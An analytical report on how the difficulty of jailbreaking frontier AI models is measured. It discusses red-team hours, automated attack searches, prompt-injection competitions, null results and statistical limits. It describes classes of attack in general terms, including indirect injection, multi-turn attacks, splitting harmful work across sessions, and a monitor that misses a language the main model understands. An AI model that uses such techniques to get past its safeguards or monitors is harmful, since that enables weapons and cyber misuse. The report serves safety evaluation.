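OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used far more computing than any of these studies. It took more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI combined several kinds of automated search, including attackers that learned by trial and error. OpenAI then tried the resulting attacks on long cybersecurity tasks in which the model used tools hundreds of times. This method is much closer to an adaptive attack than FAR.AI's fixed prompts, and it covers the kind of work FAR.AI left out.

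OpenAI's figure of 700,000 GPU-hours is the total for the search, so the effort per jailbreak depends on how many it found. If the search produced 700 distinct universal jailbreaks, each took 1,000 GPU-hours on average. If it produced seven, each took 100,000, which would make the model look a hundred times harder to break. The total also doesn't show how the hours were divided between training the automated attackers and using them, or how many of the later hours were used on versions that OpenAI had already repaired.

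A large total is evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously, and the searches probably helped it remove many of the jailbreaks that similar programs would find. UK AISI's results for the same model showed that people could still find others.

The preview edition of OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 gave the figure as "over 700,000" GPU-hours. The release edition repeated it, although the company had said that the search would continue. The number is best read as a rounded minimum. A total of 1.4 million GPU-hours for a later model would not mean it was twice as hard to jailbreak, because more chips might simply have been available for testing.

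## Comparing one model generation with the next

When a developer reports that its new model took longer to jailbreak than the previous one, the tests may have differed as well as the models. The requests, the success threshold, the version of the safeguards, and the testers' access, skill and tools can all change between tests, and any one of these changes alone can raise or lower the number of hours.

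### What has to stay the same

The choice of requests can determine which model looks safer. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks against three Anthropic models on the same 7,826 harmful requests. Franco used two kinds of attack on all three models, a search that keeps revising its prompts and a single attempt at persuasion. Five AI models from different companies judged the answers, and Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of them agreed that it was.

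| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 (newest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

The newest model did worst overall, but not on every subject. Opus 4.8 was weakest on exploits and ransomware, where attacks on both Fable models almost never succeeded. Persuasion worked 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1 when the subject was psychological manipulation. A test limited to those cyber requests would have shown clear progress from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1, but one limited to manipulation would probably have shown a sharp decline.

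A success threshold can become easier to meet as models improve, even if its wording stays the same. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and measured how much the models' performance fell on five benchmarks. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, but the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. Under UK AISI's accuracy test, a jailbreak that degrades Haiku's answers too much to qualify as a success could still qualify on Opus. Testers might therefore finish sooner on Opus even if both models had identical safeguards.

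Access can also change the result in either direction, and not only through inside information and account bans. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without classifiers. This fairly represents what a determined attacker would face. But if a company published the weights of one model and kept its successor closed, the successor could score higher because of the classifiers around it, even if the model's own refusals had not changed.

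Attackers' tools also improve between tests. An AI model wrote the attacks in Franco's study, and Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacker than the other two models because the original was no longer the strongest available. The newer attacker might explain much of Fable 5.1's poor result on persuasion, where the attacker has one attempt and good writing probably matters most. When Franco counted only requests that the models answered, the search succeeded at similar rates against all three (10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%). The study is therefore better evidence that Fable 5 improved on Opus 4.8, since both faced the same attacker, than that Fable 5.1 got worse.

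Developers also learn, and they often block public jailbreaks. In a hypothetical example, model B differs from model A only in that the developer has blocked one public jailbreak. A team that used this jailbreak to break A in 10 minutes needs 8 hours to invent another for B, so B looks 48 times as hard to break. Another team broke A before the public jailbreak existed, spending 8 hours on its own method. It adapts that method to B in one hour, so B looks one-eighth as hard to break.

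Some developers don't fix even public jailbreaks before releasing their next model. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), a jailbreak published for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A tester who didn't know about it might have spent hours developing a new method and reported that the model was much harder to jailbreak than it was.

A model's name doesn't identify its safeguards, because developers keep adjusting them after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46% of the hazardous prompts in one run and 74% in a later one. The model itself declined the prompts in the first run, but a classifier blocked almost all of those refused in the later one. Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5% in early October 2026 to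 about 80% a month later. The prompts contain no jailbreaks, so the refusal rates don't measure the effort needed to break a model's safeguards, but they show that testers who return to a model after a few weeks may be attacking a different system.

Safeguard settings can make an even larger difference before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test in which an AI agent should refuse to help evade the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas the older GPT-6 Astra had refused all of them under similar conditions. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. With the full production safeguards on, every version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request. A comparison of the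 two models could therefore show a collapse in refusals or no change, depending on the settings.

### Why two results are not a trend

UK AISI took 10 minutes to jailbreak one system and 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later. In April 2026 it took six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, though for cybersecurity rather than biology. The earlier increase was 42-fold, which is a doubling roughly every five weeks. Another year of growth at that rate would have raised the time to more than 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work.

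The UK AI Security Institute wrote that its *Frontier AI Trends Report* should not be read as a forecast. Counting an extra hour of preparation in both tests would lengthen the doubling time from five weeks to about nine.

A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit can't show how much of the difference between them is due to chance or to the choice of systems. Davies compared two recent models, one that took 30 minutes to jailbreak and one that took 5 hours. If the 30-minute model was released second, the same calculation would show safeguards getting ten times worse.

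### Capability or investment

Davies credits targeted investment by companies for making models harder to jailbreak. When he started in the field, people thought that smarter models might understand what an attacker was doing and refuse to help, but he has seen no evidence that this is the main cause of the improvement. If greater intelligence alone makes models harder to jailbreak, buyers can expect the next model to be safer whoever makes it, whereas an improvement that comes from work on safeguards will last only as long as the company keeps doing that work.

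Much of the evidence on capability comes from a competition that Gray Swan and UK AISI ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, competing for $171,800 in prizes. The agents used 22 models from eight companies, and the organisers hid the models' names. In 44 scenarios with simulated tools, the agents had to follow rules such as keeping other patients' medical records private or selling insulin at the legal price. Automated judges graded the attempts, and government experts were available to review appeals.

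Participants could attack directly through the chat or use indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent will read. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Participants got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had targeted.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks as a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. UK AISI used attacks from the competition to compare each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. More capable models were slightly more robust, but a linear fit on GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). GPT-4.5, for instance, was roughly ten times as large as GPT-4o and more capable, but not correspondingly harder to attack.

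With so few models, this estimate is very uncertain. If UK AISI's chart includes 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about -0.2 to 0.7, so capability could account for anywhere from none to almost half of the variation. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because models from the same company tended to share weaknesses and so aren't fully independent.

The small positive correlation might also reflect investment rather than capability, because companies with the most capable models often have the most money to spend on safeguards. Differences in safety training could equally hide a real benefit of capability. UK AISI's chart doesn't measure investment, so the 90% of the variation that capability leaves unexplained isn't evidence that investment matters. These attacks also tested whether agents would follow many kinds of rules, whereas the 10-minute and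 7-hour tests covered only biological misuse.

Differences within a single model are better evidence for the effect of investment in safeguards. Davies's team, for example, found a 30-fold gap between biological misuse and other harmful requests. GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal rate rose from 2% to 100% after OpenAI changed the model's safeguards. UK AISI also notes that its biological jailbreaks took longer after companies added new layers of protection. These cases show that work on safeguards can make a very large difference, but they don't rule out a smaller contribution from capability.

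Greater capability can help the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a model may understand a language that the weaker model monitoring it does not. Upgrading the main model but not the monitor could therefore make the whole system easier to jailbreak.

### Whether reasoning helps

UK AISI lists OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about its safety policy, among the measures that came before the improvement in biological safeguards. This fits both explanations, because reasoning is a capability, but a company has to choose to train a model to use it for safety.

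In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much computation the models spent on reasoning. They gave the models no extra training against the attacks. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker tried to make it answer 42. As thinking time increased, the success rate of many such attacks fell towards zero.

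The results for harmful requests were mixed. Attackers often found a wording that the policy did not clearly prohibit, and having the model think for longer did not solve this problem. Zaremba and colleagues compared the model to a judge applying a law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law correctly but doesn't make a vague one clear. Jailbreak tests concern harmful requests, so the study's main result is less relevant to them than its title suggests.

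A 2024 study by Howe and colleagues found that, without special training, larger models were modestly but not reliably more robust on most tasks. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) found no significant link between size and robustness in ten newer models (a rank correlation of -0.12). In its tests, attacks spread over several messages succeeded on 83.9% of harmful requests. Switching on extended reasoning made the same model substantially more robust, which is better evidence for the effect of reasoning than a comparison of two different models.

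Other results are less consistent. In the agent competition, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning helped smaller open models resist some attacks but made them more vulnerable if the attacker could read the reasoning. Whether a developer shows or hides its model's reasoning could therefore change the result of a jailbreak test.

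*SoK* (2026), a survey that includes its own tests, reported a large improvement between generations. Attacks succeeded about 17% of the time on average against o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lowest rates among the models it covered. The survey attributes the improvement to the newer models' reasoning and safety training together, so it can't show how much reasoning contributed. Some of the more advanced attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

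Reasoning probably helps a model resist jailbreaks when the rule is clear and the attacker can't see the model's thinking. But these results are all attack success rates, so they don't show how many hours reasoning adds to an expert's work.

### Comparisons that kept the method constant

FAR.AI used its automated toolkit on xAI's Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5 among the candidates that an experienced red-teamer assembled by hand. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 overall.

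Grok 4.5 became harder to jailbreak only in biology, which suggests targeted work, perhaps on the filter that blocked most of FAR.AI's plain biology requests before the model could answer. Greater capability would probably have brought some improvement in the other domains too. The change is unlikely to be luck. If the ten jailbreaks were independent and the two models equally vulnerable, the probability that all ten would work only on the older model is about 1 in 1,000. But the jailbreaks share building blocks, so xAI might have stopped all ten by blocking a single trick.

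FAR.AI's method found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so it could not show whether Anthropic or OpenAI had made progress with their successors. Franco's search, which adapts to the model's answers, did find a difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Testers can measure an improvement only if their attacks sometimes succeed against the older model.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers far more releases. It launched on 1 December 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, and soon had reports on 78 models. Gray Swan runs new releases on its own benchmarks and keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Its tests of chemical and biological safeguards each cover 54 models. The newest results in both categories, for models from mid-November, give the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

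| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The three models came out within two days of one another, so age can't explain why biology attacks succeeded about twice as often on Google's Neon as on the two OpenAI models. This fits UK AISI's view that the developer matters more than the release date, though three models are too few to establish it. Attacks on all three models also succeeded more often in biology than in chemistry, but that may only mean that the biology attacks are stronger, so rates from the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

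When evaluators reuse the same attacks for years, later models may resist them better simply because the attacks were developed against earlier models. Gray Swan, for example, collects attacks in public competitions, where people keep what works on the models of the time. Updating the attacks solves this problem, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark has already reached version 2.0.

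Comparisons can also put new models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 agent competition late, and the organisers warned that this might have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. A likely reason is that participants had already practised on the other models.

Success rates from different competitions are a poor way to compare model generations, because the models and entrants both change. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the 2025 event. Twenty months later, in Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. The small drop is weak evidence that models improved little. Differences within the 2026 event are better evidence about the models, because people attacked them in the same competition over the same two weeks. Success rates there ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 38-fold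 gap.

### A test series that others could repeat

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. To compare one developer's successive models, a tester could follow these rules:

1. Test the old and new models in the same weeks. Recruit people with similar experience and assign each of them at random to one model, so that nobody attacks a system they already know. The developer has to keep the old model and its safeguards available.
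2. Use the same secret list of requests for both models, and report each category of misuse separately.
3. Set the success threshold in advance. Grade answers against a fixed list of correct details as well as against the same model without safeguards. Testers could also rate what each jailbreak unlocks, for example with the severity scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes.
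4. Give everyone the same documents, tools and feedback. Have a separate group work as ordinary users, with account bans switched on.
5. Record the safeguard version and leave it unchanged during the test. Send the same short set of prompts on the first and last days to check for accidental changes.
6. Try publicly known jailbreaks first, and report those results separately from the time it takes to develop a new one.
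7. Publish the hours of every tester, including those who found nothing.

A comparison with more testers can detect a smaller improvement. Suppose luck and skill commonly make one person three times as fast or as slow as a typical tester. Ten or so testers per model would then give an 80% chance of detecting a fourfold difference in jailbreak time between two models, but detecting a twofold difference would take about forty per model. Most published comparisons have a single time for each model. Even a well-run comparison covers only two models, so the developer would have to repeat it over several releases before anyone could estimate a rate of improvement.

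## Reading the record of breaks and the tests that found none

By the end of 2025, UK AISI had broken every system whose safeguards it had attacked. In 2026, several groups attacked new models and found no universal jailbreak. People overstate these results when they cite the older record to argue that the next model will be broken too, or the newer tests to argue that a model is finally secure.

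### What "every system" covers

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 report focuses on models released up to that October, so the record doesn't cover newer ones. The record also covers only the systems the red team tried to jailbreak. The institute had studied more than 30 models by then, but often for other purposes, such as measuring their skill at biology or hacking. In describing its safeguard tests, it didn't state how many systems it had attacked.

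A system appears to count as broken if the team found one universal jailbreak in one category of misuse, so the record doesn't show that the team got past every protection in every system. It also doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same, because developers gave the team inside information and OpenAI switched off account bans. Some of these jailbreaks no longer work because developers have since repaired many of the weaknesses.

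The missing number of systems matters because it affects how much the record shows about comparable systems. If such a team can jailbreak a share *s* of all comparable systems, the chance that *n* systems picked at random would all fall is *sⁿ*. If the team broke five out of five, *s* could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Ten out of ten would raise that lower limit to 74%, and thirty out of thirty to 90%. These limits are rough because the institute didn't choose its systems at random and some came from the same company.

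### From past systems to the next one

The argument that the next model will fall too has three premises:

1. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it attacked.
2. The next model has the same general kind of safeguards.
3. The people who test it will have similar skill, access and time.

The record of breaks is reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed breaks of their own systems, which they had no commercial reason to invent. The breaks continued in 2026 with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and The Decoder also reported the GPT-5.5 break.

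It is also reasonable to expect a new model's safeguards to resemble those of earlier models. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of the company's earlier ones, and OpenAI built Astra's safeguards on those of GPT-5.6. But safeguards of the same kind can differ greatly in strength, and developers can also change the range of requests a model answers. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so an attacker had to get past a block on nearly all of both subjects.

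The assumption about the testers is the weakest of the three. UK AISI had only a brief initial period to attack Fable 5 before its launch, and eWeek reported that Anthropic did not let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release.

Limited time also matters more as models get harder to jailbreak. Suppose a tester has 40 hours and the same chance of finding a jailbreak in each hour. The tester will succeed more than 99% of the time if finding one takes 7 hours on average, but only about 18% of the time if it takes 200 hours. A long run of breaks could therefore end because testers ran out of time, even if every new model still had a universal jailbreak.

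Judging by the record of breaks, a team like UK AISI's would probably break the next model if it had enough time. The tests that found no breaks are more direct evidence of how much time that would take.

### The null result for Fable 5

Anthropic published the best-known null result when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Participants in an outside bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours testing the cybersecurity safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Outside red teams had not found one for long tasks either, although Anthropic acknowledged that UK AISI had "made progress towards one". Another partner sent the model single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, with or without one of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

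Three days later, Anthropic put the total at thousands of hours, divided among the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and its own staff. It didn't publish how many hours each worked. On 30 June, after the dispute with the government, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of the model.

The result depends on a demanding definition of a universal jailbreak. In a footnote to the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that such a jailbreak lets someone use a model "as if its safeguards were not present". A method could meet UK AISI's definition and still fail on some kinds of request.

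This difference may matter for Fable 5. According to CNAS, UK AISI extended a jailbreak to longer tasks, and the institute might count it as universal even though Anthropic does not. If it does, UK AISI's record of breaking every system still holds, and Fable 5 is a null result only by Anthropic's definition.

Anthropic never presented the result as proof that no universal jailbreak existed. It wrote at launch that preventing all of them was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they used one at scale. In its 12 June statement, it added that someone would probably find one eventually.

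### What 1,000 hours can establish

A test that ends without a jailbreak gives a lower limit on the time needed to find one. The simplest calculation assumes that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that *T* hours pass without one is then:

P(no jailbreak in *T* hours) = e^(−*rT*)

The chance of finding no jailbreak falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. If the rate *r* were higher than 3/*T*, a test of *T* hours would have produced at least one jailbreak more than 95% of the time. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore 3/*T*, which is the rule of three that FAR.AI used, applied to hours instead of failed candidates.

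For 1,000 hours without a jailbreak, the upper limit is 0.003 jailbreaks per hour, or one every 334 hours. The true average could be 334 hours, 5,000 hours or far more. The table gives the limit for tests of different lengths. The last column gives the chance that one attacker would succeed within 40 hours if the true average were exactly at the limit.

| Hours without a jailbreak | Lower limit on the average time | Chance of success in 40 hours at that limit |
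|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 hours | 70% |
| 1,000 | 334 hours | 11% |
| 1,736 | 579 hours | 7% |
| 3,000 | 1,001 hours | 4% |
| 10,000 | 3,338 hours | 1% |

Cunningham and colleagues tested the final design for an estimated total of 1,736 hours. On these assumptions, their result rules out an average below about 580 hours.

When a model has "survived 1,000 hours of testing," the test supports only the claim that an attacker would need more than about 333 hours on average. The phrase can easily give the impression that an attacker would need more than 1,000.

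The number of attackers matters too. A hundred people who each spend ten hours a week on a model put in 1,000 hours a week. If a jailbreak takes 334 hours on average, they will find about three a week. If it takes a hundred times as long, they will still find the first after about eight months on average. So it is consistent for Anthropic to find no universal jailbreak before launch and still expect one later.

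By the same calculation, a single success gives only a very rough estimate of the average time needed to break a model. If one team succeeds after six hours, the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from 1.6 to 237 hours. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because experts try their ideas in a sensible order.

This also affects comparisons between an old model and a new one. Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours on each and find one jailbreak in the old model and none in the new one. If both models were equally hard to break, there would be a 50% chance that a single jailbreak would be found in the old model. With five jailbreaks, the chance that all of them would be found in the old model would be about 3%, so that result would be fairly good evidence that the new model is harder to break.

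### Why the real limit is lower

The assumption of a constant rate treats every hour of testing as equally useful, but some testers are much more skilled than others. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 hours came from people who had no realistic chance of success, and 50 came from experts. Only the experts' hours then count, and the lower limit on an expert's average time is about 17 hours. The bounty would be consistent with an expert breaking the model in two or three working days.

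Testers also repeat one another's ideas. If ten people each spend 100 hours on the same well-known techniques, they may learn little more than one person would in 100 hours. In that case the limit is closer to 33 hours than to 334.

How long each person works also matters, because attackers need time to learn how a system behaves. If any competent attacker could break a model, but only after 50 hours of practice with it, a hundred such people working ten hours each would put in 1,000 hours and find nothing. This is a realistic concern for bounties, where many entrants work only briefly.

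A null result also covers only the methods that testers had at the time, and a new technique can sharply cut the time needed to find a jailbreak. Changes to the safeguards can also make an old result out of date. Anthropic's pre-launch testing hours for Fable 5 date from before it added the classifier that blocks Amazon's method and narrowed the biology safeguards. The classifier probably made cybersecurity jailbreaks harder to find, but a later test could still give a different result.

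Developers can also produce null results by how they count rounds of testing. Suppose a company fixes each jailbreak that testers find and starts another round, stopping only when a round finds none. The company will then always have a null result to report, even if testers broke the model nine times in earlier rounds, so readers need the results of every round.

Inside access has the opposite effect. It speeds up the testers, so a limit based on their hours may be too low for an ordinary attacker. But the size of this effect is unknown, so it can't be assumed to cancel out the others.

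The "thousands of hours" reported for Fable 5 combine work by government specialists, private red teams and Anthropic's own staff, who had different skills and probably different access. This makes the total weaker evidence than it seems when compared with the bounty's 1,000 hours. If the total is 3,000 hours, the simple limit rises to about 1,000 hours. It would be most useful to know how many hours were worked by people who had previously found universal jailbreaks in similar systems.

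### Demonstrated breaks and announced ones

A month after Fable 5's launch, GPT-5.6 produced both a null result and a break. OpenAI's automated search had found universal jailbreaks before release, and the company tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model tries to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. With the safeguards set not to block anything, the model succeeded on 83.0% of tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced the model's ability.

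OpenAI reports that, with the safeguards blocking, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in its first internal tests and on none after further repairs. Four private red teams also worked on the model for more than a month, and before launch OpenAI fixed everything they reported.

The final 0% applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about. It shows that the repair worked, but not how hard it would be to find a different attack. UK AISI still found other universal jailbreaks.

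These breaks count as demonstrated because an experienced tester found them, tried them on long tasks, and gave them to the developer, which worked to reproduce them and published the result. A break that is only announced may have much less evidence behind it. In June, for example, Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots that Anthropic disputed, according to SecurityWeek. Some announced breaks turn out to be real, but outsiders can't tell which until somebody repeats the method on a list of requests.

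In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in August that a recent universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, to help with cyberattacks. They give no success rate. They also don't say who found the jailbreak, so it may be one of UK AISI's or a separate discovery, and it shouldn't count as a second independent break without more detail.

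A claim that one method works on every leading model needs even more evidence, because someone has to demonstrate it on each model. FAR.AI's results give some reason to doubt such a claim, since the many candidates that beat Grok or Gemini all failed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Weaknesses can differ even between models from the same company. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco found that those of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 barely overlapped. A shared method is still possible, since a new technique might exploit something all these models have in common.

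Franco's study is also the clearest evidence that a model can have no known universal jailbreak and still give harmful answers. Automated attacks obtained 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, usually after one or two revisions of the prompt. But the attacks wrote a new prompt for each request, so they didn't establish one reusable method. The two totals aren't directly comparable because Fable 5 faced more kinds of attack.

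OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests the model failed to refuse therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement in one layer of the safeguards, though an attacker also has to get past the classifiers. OpenAI retested Astra with jailbreaks from earlier models and ran new automated attacks, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust than Sol. The overview doesn't report how many universal jailbreaks testers found or how many hours testers spent, so readers can't treat it as a null result.

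| Model | Finding | Who confirmed it | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Universal cyber jailbreak after six hours | UK AISI and OpenAI | Demonstrated break; UK AISI could not verify the final fix |
| Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 bounty hours | Anthropic | Null result by Anthropic's definition |
| Fable 5 | Jailbreak for single exchanges in hours and for longer tasks in days | CNAS reported it | Reported break that Anthropic does not count as universal |
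| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Harmful answers to some individual requests | Franco's panel of AI judges | Demonstrated, but with a different prompt for each request |
| GPT-5.6 | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | UK AISI and OpenAI | Demonstrated breaks |
| GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak among 1,500 fixed candidates | FAR.AI | Null result for recombined public techniques |
| GPT-6 Astra | Refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests | OpenAI | Improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol; neither a break nor a null result |

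A lack of public reports about a newer model, such as Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, would be weaker evidence than any row in this table. A null result requires somebody to attack the model for a known length of time and report publicly that they failed. Without such a report, outsiders can't tell whether testers failed, succeeded in private, or never tried.

Successful attackers may stay silent because of a bounty's confidentiality rules or for other reasons. Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training program MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, write that developers grade jailbreak reports themselves and have an incentive to rate them as less serious. The two also write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced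 instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Both writers have a stake in the issue, since they find jailbreaks and want better ways to report them. Still, their account is a reason to interpret the absence of published jailbreaks differently from one program to another. Anthropic's program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company. The public would therefore be more likely to hear of a universal cyber jailbreak than of a biological one, which falls under a confidential bounty. However, the cybersecurity program doesn't pay, so the most skilled attackers may work elsewhere.

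### Whether full robustness is possible

Developers tend to present universal jailbreaks as unavoidable, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI proves this in the documents where it says so. Their statements are expert judgements that fit the record so far, and they are also convenient for companies that need to explain future breaks.

One argument that jailbreaks can't be fully prevented is that people can phrase a request in endlessly many ways, and a developer can test only a tiny fraction of them. If the safeguards make even one mistake in a million attempts, an attacker with good software may find it. This makes it very likely that some jailbreak exists, but it is a weaker argument for universal jailbreaks, which require the safeguards to make the same kind of mistake on many different requests. Safeguards could make many scattered mistakes without repeating the same kind across requests.

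Missing context is a deeper problem. Anthropic notes in explaining its cybersecurity rules that legitimate and harmful work can differ only in who is doing it and whether they have permission. A security consultant and a criminal might send exactly the same request, and a system that sees only the text will either refuse the consultant or help the criminal, however accurate its classifiers become. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the threats to Astra that an attacker can also divide a harmful project into steps that are acceptable on their own and spread them across sessions and accounts.

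These problems probably have no complete solution for a public model that stays useful, but developers can reduce them by checking who the user is. OpenAI and Anthropic both give approved professionals access to abilities they block for the public. The problems have little to do with universal jailbreaks as testers define them, because testers mostly use requests that are plainly harmful in themselves.

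Any claim of impossibility must also be limited to models that answer a reasonable range of questions, since a model that refused everything would be fully robust.

The opposing view is that jailbreaks are an engineering problem, which fits UK AISI's finding that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on investment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject Google's position that fixing jailbreaks takes long work across several disciplines, and point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

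Franco's results support this view up to a point. Fable 5's safeguards stopped nearly all ready-made disguises for harmful requests, such as encoded text, which succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts. Attackers did much better when they revised their prompts after each refusal, and the strongest attack of this kind succeeded on 393 of 7,826 requests.

A developer may not need to eliminate every error in its safeguards to prevent serious misuse. OpenAI expects that harmful cyber work takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If a jailbreak has an independent 90% chance of working at each exchange, it has about a 0.5% chance of working 50 times in a row. An attacker can retry failed steps, so the real chance of finishing would be higher, but each retry takes time and may draw attention. A universal jailbreak that works almost every time would need few retries.

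Both views predict that a strong team will find universal jailbreaks in today's models, and a proof that every model has one would put no upper limit on the hours needed to find it. They disagree about whether repairs make the next jailbreak harder to find or only remove the last one. Repeated tests by the same team could help settle this, since the time needed to find a jailbreak should rise from round to round if the repairs address whole classes of attack. OpenAI didn't publish how long UK AISI took in each round against GPT-5.6.

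## Judging how much protection the effort buys

A jailbreak time measures how long someone took to find the jailbreak. How well that effort protects everyone else also depends on what the attacker is planning, how many people can reuse the method, how quickly the developer blocks it, and whether another model would serve the attacker just as well.

### Seven hours in a six-month project

Someone who works full-time on a biological weapon for six months puts in about 1,000 hours. If jailbreaking a model adds seven hours, the safeguards lengthen the project by less than 1%. Few people willing to spend six months on a weapon would give up over one extra day. On this view, even the better-protected system in UK AISI's comparison would hardly slow a serious attacker.

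It is fairer to compare the effort of jailbreaking a model with the time the model saves, which may be much less than the length of the project. If the model saves only five hours, jailbreaking it isn't worth the effort. But a model that saves so little on a six-month project isn't very dangerous, so the objection still holds for the models people worry about most.

The seven hours were an expert's time, and the UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer. As an illustration, a novice who took 50 times as long would need 350 hours, or almost nine weeks of full-time work. That could well deter people, but nobody has measured how much longer novices actually take.

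Some evidence suggests that novices can get a lot of help from AI models without an expert's jailbreak. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult questions and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with access to several AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

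The study did not test whether novices can find a universal jailbreak. Its questions came from biology benchmarks, and the models may have treated many of them as ordinary science. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic has protected with classifiers, and some participants already had experience writing prompts. Still, a novice who can get useful answers by asking several models in turn may not need to repeat the expert's seven hours of work.

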